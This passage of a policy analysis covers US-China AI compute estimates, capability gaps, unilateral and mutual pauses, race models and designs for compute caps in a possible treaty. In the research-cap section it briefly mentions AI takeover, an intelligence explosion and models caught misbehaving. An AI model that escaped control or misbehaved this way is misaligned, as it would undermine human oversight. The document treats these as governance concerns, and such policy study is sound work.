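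A second Epoch method, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), uses chip sales to estimate who owns the chips. By this method, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The figure is lower partly because it excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Counting smuggled chips raises China's share of world compute from 5 percent to about 8 percent at Epoch's median estimate, and to between 6 and 13 percent across its range. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch also credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million. China's 5 percent share, without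 the smuggled chips, is therefore about 1 million.

The smuggling estimate could rise. *No Red Flags*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of power draw. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 came to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the same rate, 1.5 gigawatts would be nearly 1.4 million, close to the top of Epoch's range, although some of those chips may have arrived in 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats the verified figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because much of the country's infrastructure is hard to observe.

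This makes it awkward for China to declare an accurate baseline. If Beijing declared all its compute, it would be admitting to chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. If it left those chips out, perhaps a third of its compute would go undeclared. An American negotiator who wants an accurate count may have to offer some form of amnesty for chips already in China, which would be hard to defend in Congress.

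Any baseline will also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world owned at the start of the year. It expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 880,000, or less than 4 percent as much. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, Huawei would produce only 6 percent as much as Nvidia. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

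American policy may affect the compute gap between the two countries more than Chinese factories do. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects how many times larger the compute installed in the United States will be than all the compute available to Chinese firms.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows quickly | 2030, if it grows slowly |
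|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent American compute through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips, smuggling and rented compute | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two. Even so, the US government could change the ratio more by altering its export rules than most compute caps would. A Chinese negotiator who accepted a ratio would therefore have good reason to ask Washington to promise not to raise it soon afterward.

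### Why national totals mislead

Developers, rather than countries, train models, and each uses only the chips it can get. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The ranges around these estimates are wide. Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips among research, advertising and cloud customers.

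The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, less than a third of the world total. Most of the American lead in compute therefore does not belong to the companies building the strongest models. China's entire stock at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, was only about as large as OpenAI's share.

That can reassure or alarm an American, depending on how China uses its chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in a supplement to its *AI 2027* scenario that the compute concentrated in a single project matters more than the national total. In the scenario, China puts two-thirds of its chips into one national project. Two-thirds of a 10 percent share would be just under 7 percent of the world's compute, while OpenAI had almost 9 percent at the end of 2025. With a seventh of America's compute, China could run a project not much smaller than the largest American one. It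 would have to take chips from ordinary Chinese businesses, but it wouldn't need new ones, so a pledge that limited only national totals would not cover the change.

Nothing suggests that China has done this yet. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Epoch's estimates by developer cover only American companies so far, so they don't show how much compute the best-equipped Chinese laboratory uses.

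Even the meaning of "Chinese compute" is open to argument. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Chinese developers have rented computing in other countries. A data centre in Malaysia might belong to a Singaporean company, contain American chips and have one customer, a laboratory in Beijing. It would count as Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use. Use is the most relevant of the three for a limit on AI development, but it is also the easiest to change and the hardest to see from outside.

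The conversion into H100-equivalents also favours one side or the other. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half as much arithmetic as an H100 but moves data to and from memory about as fast. It therefore counts as half an H100 for work that depends on arithmetic, and perhaps a whole one for some of the work of serving customers, where memory speed often matters most. Huawei's less mature software lowers the chip's real performance further. Two delegations could argue over the conversion for a long time, as people did over missile throw-weight in Senator Jackson's day.

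### The capability gap

Estimates of the gap between models also depend on what the evaluator tests. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable, though imperfect, stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

Using its own index of many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026.

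*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers can't see. The gap is probably wider on private benchmarks because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can practise on. If so, public scores make the follower look closer than it is.

The follower is further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks and scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

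Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute (AISI), jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave models a known software flaw and measured whether they could build a complete working attack from it. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. This gap can't be converted into a lag in months without knowing when American models scored 32 percent.

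In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on offensive cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the gap was four months measured to the release and five measured to the publication of the weights.

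All these estimates leave out unreleased models. American laboratories have stronger models than they have released, and can use them for research in the meantime. If they use each new model internally for two months before releasing it, and Chinese laboratories release theirs at once, a public gap of four months means a real gap of six. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) observes that they seem to be moving towards keeping their best work proprietary.

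A pledge about cyberattacks could sensibly use the gap in cybersecurity, and one about recursive self-improvement could use the gap in AI research ability between the two countries' best internal models. The second measure would be more useful, but only the laboratories could supply the figures. Until they do, a drafter would be wise to work out the terms for gaps of both four and seven months, and to be suspicious of any pledge that looks fair at only one.

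### Turning a pause into an effective delay

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data.) The AI Futures Project estimates that this would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though its forecasters think their model slightly understates the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

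A nominal six-week pause thus amounts to less than a tenth of that in practice. This assumes, most importantly, that the rest of the company's research continues. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that other laboratories follow the same pattern. A company that postpones a final run can keep testing ideas, improving existing models and preparing a better recipe for that run.

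Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day waiting period, during which it would not use a new frontier model for capabilities research. Although 14 days is a third of six weeks, the modelled effect is much larger. If a developer kept up the practice throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay an AI that fully automates AI research and development by a median of about two weeks, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of about four weeks.

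This is probably because the wait recurs. Each new model helps build the next, so each wait delays everything after it, and the later milestone comes after more waits. Postponing a single training run delays one step, which the company can partly work around.

The project also modelled the longer wait that Amodei recommends for legislation, 60 to 90 days. This wait delays the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5. The modellers assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, and they call these assumptions generous. All the figures are medians of wide distributions. They also depend on the view that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI. If AI is less useful for research than the modellers expect, withholding a model for two weeks will delay progress by less than two weeks.

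These estimates concern when a capability first arrives, so they apply mainly to the leader. The same rule could affect a follower quite differently. A Chinese laboratory whose models are less helpful in research is slowed less by setting them aside. If a 14-day wait delays the American developer by 14 days and the Chinese one by 7, then by the formula in the last section the American lead shrinks by a week, even though both sides fully obey the rule.

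A delay in pretraining could work the other way. A laboratory with few chips may need most of them for one large run, and may have fewer useful experiments to fall back on if it can't start that run. It might then lose more than the two or three days a richer rival loses, or it might lose nothing if it was waiting for chips anyway. A drafter who wants equal effective delay would need to know which case describes the main Chinese developers, and the published modelling doesn't show which.

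### What happens if only the leader stops

American officials usually treat a unilateral pause as an advantage for China. In the simplest version of the argument, a country six months ahead loses its lead if it stops for six months, and falls behind if it stops for longer.

That calculation assumes that China would keep moving at its present speed without new American models to follow. *America First*, an essay written after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, points out that some of the people who warn that China would overtake a slower United States also say that Chinese developers keep up largely by copying American models. If they are right about the copying, slowing down the United States would also slow China, and the United States might be able to slow the world down without a treaty.

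One analyst estimates that the best Chinese models are about where the American frontier was six months ago, but that if the United States stopped, China would need roughly 10 to 14 months to reach the same point, because Chinese laboratories could no longer distil each new American model or learn from watching what American researchers tried. Covering six months of progress in 10 months means working at 60 percent of the former speed, and covering it in 14 means working at 43 percent. The following results assume that the leader begins six months ahead and stops for six months.

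| Follower's speed during the pause | Progress it makes | Lead that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months' worth | None |
| 60 percent | 3.6 months' worth | 2.4 months |
| 43 percent | 2.6 months' worth | 3.4 months |

On these assumptions, a six-month pause shortens the leader's lead by about three months, and a twelve-month pause would leave the leader anywhere from slightly behind to slightly ahead. But if the true starting gap is only four months, as on Epoch's general index, a six-month pause leaves the leader between 0.4 and 1.4 months ahead.

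The 10 to 14 months is a guess and may be too long, because American models would presumably stay on sale during the pause and Chinese developers could go on learning from them. American companies might also release models they had finished before the pause, giving Chinese developers new material for months. *America First* acknowledges that copying does not explain everything Kimi K3 can do, and that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models. This would be well worth doing, since Washington could use a good measurement to work out how long it could safely pause.

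China could overtake the United States sooner than the simple calculation implies if the United States paused just before building AI systems that sharply accelerate AI research, and China built them during the pause. China could then pull away before American laboratories had restarted their work. Theft would be even faster, because China would catch up overnight if it stole the weights of the best American model. An American president considering a unilateral pause would therefore want to know both how long the lead is and how soon American intelligence would notice a Chinese breakthrough.

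Anthropic also argues for protecting the lead because developers in a close race would feel pressure to skip safety measures. It believes that stricter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would make a six-month pause much less frightening. But Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by exploiting gaps in the export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. That supports closing the gaps, but it equally supports the claim that Chinese progress would slow if American progress did.

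The AI Futures Project accepts the risk of a pause and wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to reach an international agreement. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The project doesn't think the United States can solve the problem alone, because it believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

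The numbers support a short unilateral pause. With a six-month lead, the United States could probably pause for two or three months and still be ahead, but it could not do so for two years. Two or three months is long enough to make Beijing an offer and find out whether it is interested.

If Chinese laboratories would slow by half without American models to study, then a pause that also stopped American releases would deprive China of a source of progress that the United States doesn't need. *America First* acknowledges that American laboratories could slow the release of new capabilities while continuing to advance internally, and so keep their lead. It also notes that Chinese leaders have already publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI. A Chinese official who read the essay could reasonably conclude that "pacing" would stop China from learning from American models but would only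 stop the United States from publishing its advances.

The complaint is weaker when American laboratories actually stop, because a unilateral American pause narrows the gap in every row of the table. But a mutual pause with equal delays would still keep China in second place, and no measurement of the gap will make that acceptable to China. Measurement can only establish how many months China would remain behind, and therefore how much compensation it might ask for.

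### Chips that arrive during a pause

A pause on training doesn't stop anyone from buying chips unless it says so. Suppose that the United States and China had both stopped large training runs for the first half of 2026. By Epoch's estimates, the United States began the year with about 15 million H100-equivalents and China with about 2 million. Half of Nvidia's expected output for the year is 11.5 million. If 78 percent of it had gone to the United States, the American total would have risen by 9 million, to 24 million. Half of Huawei's expected output would have raised the Chinese total to about 2.4 million. The American advantage would have grown from 7.5 times to nearly 10 times while both countries were supposedly standing still. (Imports, legal or smuggled, would have improved the Chinese figure somewhat.)

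A Chinese negotiator could therefore say that a pause on training alone is worse than a freeze, because the leader's advantage would grow during the pause. An American could answer that most of those chips serve customers, and that a company can't be expected to cancel its data centres because it has postponed a model. Both points are sound. The pause also poses a safety problem, because when it ended, each side could use its accumulated chips for a much larger training run than it could have attempted before, undoing some of the delay at once.

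Export policy could reverse the result. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimates that if the United States sold China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Such a sale during a pause would add far more to China's computing power than six months of its own chip production.

Chinese chipmaking matters more in a long pause. Over six months, Huawei adds so little that a drafter could almost ignore it. Over four years, counting Huawei's chips lowers Rhodium's figure for the American advantage from 17-fold to fivefold. The United States would therefore have reason to prefer short, renewable pauses, while China could be patient if it trusted its chip industry.

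### Formal models of a race

Anthropic's claim that a close race is bad for safety has a mathematical counterpart in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

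The teams differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader takes care *s*, the follower can win only by taking less care than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays back as long as

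(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to gamble, so its level of care is its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the probability of avoiding disaster is 60 percent. If the lead is halved to 0.15, the probability falls to 30 percent. If enmity is then halved to 0.25, the probability returns to 60 percent.

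An American can cite the first half of that example to argue for keeping the lead, and a diplomat can cite the second half to argue for a deal, even one that shrinks the lead. In this model, a pledge that shortened the lead by a third but halved each side's fear of the other's success would make both safer. A pledge that preserved the lead but left China feeling cheated might make both less safe.

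For an American laboratory, the lead that matters is over its nearest rival, which is probably another American laboratory. Epoch's compute estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more at the end of 2025. A six-month lead over China does little for safety if the first American company to slow down loses to another American one, which is a good argument for settling terms among the American companies first.

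Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks, on average, the more they know about their own skill and their rivals'. This weakens the case for both governments publishing their baselines. A team that learns it is just behind has a reason to gamble, and may be more cautious if it doesn't know. But the teams in the model can't negotiate, and governments would find it hard to write a reciprocal pledge without a shared baseline.

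The model also assumes that each team chooses its level of care once, that the first to finish takes everything, and that care always slows a team down. None of these assumptions is quite true of the United States and China, which adjust their behaviour every month and might both go on to build powerful AI. It would therefore be unwise to treat the formula's result as an actual probability of disaster.

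Robert Trager and co-authors later studied a model in which developers divide their effort between performance and safety. In this model, better safety research does not always reduce the total risk, because a developer that can make its systems safe with less effort may respond by building something more powerful. Similarly, if the two countries paused for six months to improve their safety methods and then went back to racing, they might use some of the improvement to go faster.

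## Setting limits on computing power

Negotiators will probably try to limit compute before capability, because chips are physical objects and operations are easier to count than abilities. A pledge could limit the size of a single training run, the number of chips in a country, the number of chips a country adds, or the compute developers use for research. The United States has roughly 15 million H100-equivalents and China has roughly 2 million, so these four designs would affect the two countries very differently.

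| Design | Whom it binds in late 2026 | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on one training run | Both sides, the leader alone, or neither, depending on the level | Better software and many smaller runs |
| Equal ceiling on a country's chips | The leader alone, unless the ceiling is below 2 million | Using chips in other countries |
| Freeze on new chips | Both, though the leader cancels far larger orders | Moving old chips from customers to research |
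| Research compute cap | Any developer that spends more than the cap on research | Calling research something else |

### Where to put a ceiling on training runs

Suppose the leader's largest training run takes 100 units of compute and the follower's takes 20, and that without a limit each side would quadruple its largest run every year.

| Ceiling | Effect on the leader | Effect on the follower |
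|---|---|---|
| 10, below both | Must cut its largest run by 90 percent | Must cut its largest run by half |
| 50, between them | Must cut its largest run by half | Can keep growing for about 8 months |
| 200, above both | Can keep growing for 6 months | Can keep growing for about 20 months |

The lowest ceiling works much like a freeze, which favours the leader, even though it seems to demand the most of the leader. It applies only to new training runs, so the leader keeps the model it built with 100 units of computing power and the follower keeps the one it built with 20. Neither can build a better model by using more computing power. Equal ceilings favour the follower only when the leader has to give up something it already has, and no one gives up a trained model unless the pledge requires it.

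The middle ceiling suits the follower best. For the first 8 months it binds only the leader, so an American critic would be right to call it a unilateral pause during that period, even though China had also signed. The highest ceiling binds neither country at signing, so it is the easiest to agree on, but from month 6 to month 20 it also binds only the leader. If the follower is short of chips, it will take longer to reach either ceiling and will benefit less from being unconstrained until then.

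A ceiling at any level still allows research to continue. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying training runs without slowing software progress produces a "software overhang", a store of improvements not yet used in a large run. Capability could then jump when the ceiling rises. China could also steal the improvements in the meantime, in which case both sides would use research that the leader had funded.

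The method of enforcement also affects who bears the burden. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that tools for checking what chips are doing aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. Customers would then lose service as well, and most of that service runs on American chips.

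### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until they know how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with restrictions that might last for decades. They describe their numbers as best guesses. The training rules are:

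- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** banned.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer must report the run beforehand and hand over its code and data for inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** free of oversight.
- **Further training of an existing model:** banned above 10²³ FLOP.

(The commentary on the draft describes the middle band as needing a report but not approval, which contradicts the article itself. Anyone borrowing the text should settle which is meant.)

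The ban's threshold is below the computing power used in both countries' largest training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers around the world had trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold. Companies could keep running those models. The draft therefore resembles the lowest ceiling in the example, and would leave American companies with better models than any Chinese developer could lawfully build. A government might accept that if it feared superintelligence more than its rival, but neither Beijing nor Washington has given any sign that it does.

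The chip rules would apply to any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. Each country would then update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The threshold is so low because 16 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴.

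The training and chip limits are identical for both countries, and the register requires them to declare their chips but not to hold equal numbers. The draft addresses their unequal starting positions more through its rules on control and trade. The United States and China would be the first two members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, so China would have the same veto as the United States, which has seven times its compute. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, which would reverse current American policy. Sales of the machines that make chips would need the council's consensus, so the United States could still block them.

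Scher and colleagues distinguish chips from chip factories because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many. They worry that a country could join the agreement, build up its own supply chain and then leave. China could therefore buy chips but would still depend on the sellers, which is better than its position in late 2026 but far from parity. The council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, which would slow the growth of the American stock more than the Chinese one.

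### Limits on chips

An equal ceiling of 5 million H100-equivalents would require the United States to switch off two-thirds of its compute and would let China more than double its own. A ceiling low enough to constrain China would require the United States to switch off nearly nine-tenths. Since most of those chips serve ordinary businesses and consumers, no American government is likely to accept either ceiling.

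A freeze on new chips would let both countries keep their existing chips running, but the United States would give up more new ones. At 2026 rates, American buyers would give up about 18 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia in a year, while China would give up Huawei's 880,000 and whatever it could import. Because the American stock is growing faster, a freeze would at first leave China better off than no freeze would. Rhodium Group projects that the American advantage will grow by 2027 under strict export controls, but shrink by 2030 if Washington relaxes them and Chinese chipmaking grows quickly. China should therefore prefer a short freeze if it expects strict controls, and no freeze if it expects looser controls and rapid growth in its chipmaking.

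*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a complete freeze on compute would gradually bring progress towards a halt. But the model rules out by assumption a runaway improvement in software, which many supporters of a freeze fear most.

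A freeze also leaves developers free to take over chips from other users. Five American developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. They could more than double that without any new chips if they outbid other American users. Chinese developers could do the same on a smaller scale.

Chips also wear out, so a long freeze has to allow replacements and measure them by computing power. Under export controls, an American company could replace an old Nvidia chip with a new one, while a Chinese company might have to use a Huawei chip or smuggle in an Nvidia one. Unless the US government licensed replacements, the freeze would gradually reduce China's computing power.

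### Research compute caps

A research compute cap limits how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable, but lets them keep their chips and customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a system in which each company would log every job it runs, with the user, chip type and hours used. The company would sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, publish the totals and have an independent auditor check them. In their example, a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent for customers cuts the research share to 19 percent and raises the customer share to 51 percent.

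Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the runaway stage of recursive self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

Such a cap would be very restrictive. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights may have even less customer demand to use its chips for, because other companies can serve its models. It would have to rent chips out or leave them idle. A company with a huge consumer business, such as ByteDance, would find the cap much easier to meet.

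An earlier proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, used minimums instead. Companies would devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. They would publish the results of the safety research and most of the code. Publication reduces the need for an auditor to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this share to improve capabilities would be helping its competitors. In an agreement between countries, though, those competitors would include the other country's laboratories, and the leading country would probably reveal more.

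The main alternative is to require a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a developer can proceed without unacceptable danger. In the AI Futures Project's version, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month. In the summer of 2026 the project considered this the better system if regulators ran it well. A constant research cap gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but time is worth more later, when stronger AI can help with safety research. A risk limit also rewards specific precautions, such as withdrawing a model caught misbehaving.

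By December the project favoured compute caps. Lifland preferred them to blocking models that reach set capability levels without better safeguards, and thought that, given the state of risk assessment, disputes over which models to block were unavoidable. The project's summer proposal had already listed several advantages of compute rules. Auditors can count compute, whereas companies can pressure assessors into calling their systems safe. A government can use a biased assessment to punish a company it dislikes, but a compute rule applies equally to all frontier companies. A numerical rule also makes corruption easier to prove.

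These arguments are even stronger between rival governments. The AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to find it harder to agree on auditors than a single government would to choose them. Washington would probably not halt an American company because a Chinese assessor put its monthly risk at 1.2 percent. A cap on computing power is cruder, but each side could at least explain to the other what would count as a breach.

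A percentage cap preserves the ratio between the two sides, just as proportional cuts do, but it allows more research compute as a company's total compute grows. A developer that cut research from 64 percent of its compute to 15 percent, while its total compute grew 2.5 times a year, would be back to its original amount of research compute in about 19 months.

The definition of the total matters just as much. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million. A 15 percent cap would allow 750,000 if the total is what Google owns, but 240,000 if it is what Google DeepMind uses. If China put all its chips under one national developer, the same cap would allow that developer 300,000, more than the 260,000 it would allow OpenAI. An absolute cap, such as 200,000 H100-equivalents for research per developer, would avoid both problems. It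 would mainly bind American companies, so it is one of the ceilings that favour the follower.

Other versions of a cap would be easier to accept at first. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a developer approaches the cap, and a ceiling on single training runs as a backstop. IFP, an American think tank, would shift compute to customers or safety work only if automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk. As the leader, the United States would presumably cross that threshold first, so this apparently neutral condition would bind it before China.

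*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) questions whether capability research needs to shrink. In its economic model of one laboratory, safety research can get extra compute from the share that serves customers, without delaying new capabilities. Making this shift early lowers the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cuts capability research.

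If Gan is right, the two countries could each promise compute for safety research and avoid the argument over the lead, since neither side's timeline would change. But the result depends on how much safety research achieves with a given amount of compute, which nobody knows well. It also leaves a 51 percent chance of catastrophe in the more dangerous case, so there is still good reason to look for more time.

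### Rules for counting

*Comparing different chips.* Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by arithmetic speed alone, at 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. They leave out memory because they think it matters less overall. Under a cap, this omission would favour China, because Huawei's chips compare better with the H100 on memory speed than on arithmetic. The advantage would extend to research, which now often involves running models, for example as coding agents. A better method would be to run the same few jobs on both kinds of chip and agree on one conversion rate for training and another for running models. The parties would have to repeat the tests as Huawei's software improved.

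The same chips can serve customers by day and do research by night, so a research cap has to count chip-hours, as Larsen and Dean propose. Even then, a developer could use all its chips for research for 3 hours and 36 minutes every night and stay within a 15 percent cap. If the pledge averaged use over a year, the developer could use them all for research for 54 days in a row, long enough for a very large training run. Preventing that would require a short averaging period, perhaps a week, or a separate limit on single training runs.

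Running models for customers can also help research. A company could train on its customers' conversations, or have an outside firm use its models to produce training data and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban both. Idle chips also need a rule, because if they count towards the total, a company can raise its research allowance by buying chips and not using them.

The MIRI draft makes each country register the clusters within its jurisdiction, so if Malaysia joined, a Chinese company's chips there would appear on Malaysia's register. Counting by location would leave such chips out of China's total, which is already a practical problem. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences are understood to allow each approved Chinese company up to 100,000 H200 chips, but that most must stay outside mainland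 China. A research cap should therefore count chips by user.

*Smuggled chips.* A register that lists serial numbers could reveal who sold each smuggled chip, which gives China another reason to leave those chips off it. Nvidia plans location checks for cloud companies outside the United States, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Beijing, but not always whether it is in Hong Kong or Shenzhen. Any undeclared chip that is found should count against its holder, with a lighter penalty for chips declared before a deadline.

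Better software reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate Scher and colleagues use. To hold capability steady, the threshold for their ban would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10²³ after one year and 10²³ after two. In a little over four years it would reach 10²², the level below which they now allow training without oversight. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold on its own.

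For this reason the MIRI draft also restricts research into better methods. A compute cap would restrain some of that research indirectly, because experiments need chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used in Llama 3, an American model, and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required had doubled every year, so a fixed cap should restrain such work more over time. But Barnett cautions against relying on compute caps alone. Laboratories could still develop ideas that need little compute, and one used to working with few chips might be better at finding them.

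### Export controls as part of the balance

American export controls already limit China's compute. If they continue during a freeze or under a cap, China will face two limits and the United States one. Suppose both countries agree to use no more than 15 percent of their compute for research. Over the next year, total American compute grows from 10 units to 20, while China's, held back by the controls, grows from 2 to 3. The United States may now use 3 units for research and China 0.45. Although both have obeyed the same rule, the American advantage has grown from 5 times to nearly 7.

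Suppose Washington lifts the controls and the follower reaches 8 units instead, reducing the leader's advantage to 2.5 times. If the pledge collapses at the end of the year, the follower keeps the chips, and the leader has given up much of its advantage before finding out whether the pledge would work.

The controls keep changing. The United States first restricted these chips in 2022. After a 2025 summit with President Xi, President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese customers. Washington began reviewing applications individually in January 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent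 tariff.

Sales started slowly. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found in July that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible. Beijing caused some of the delay by requiring its own import licences, and it allowed the first deliveries in August. American officials were also divided. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau responsible for the controls, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

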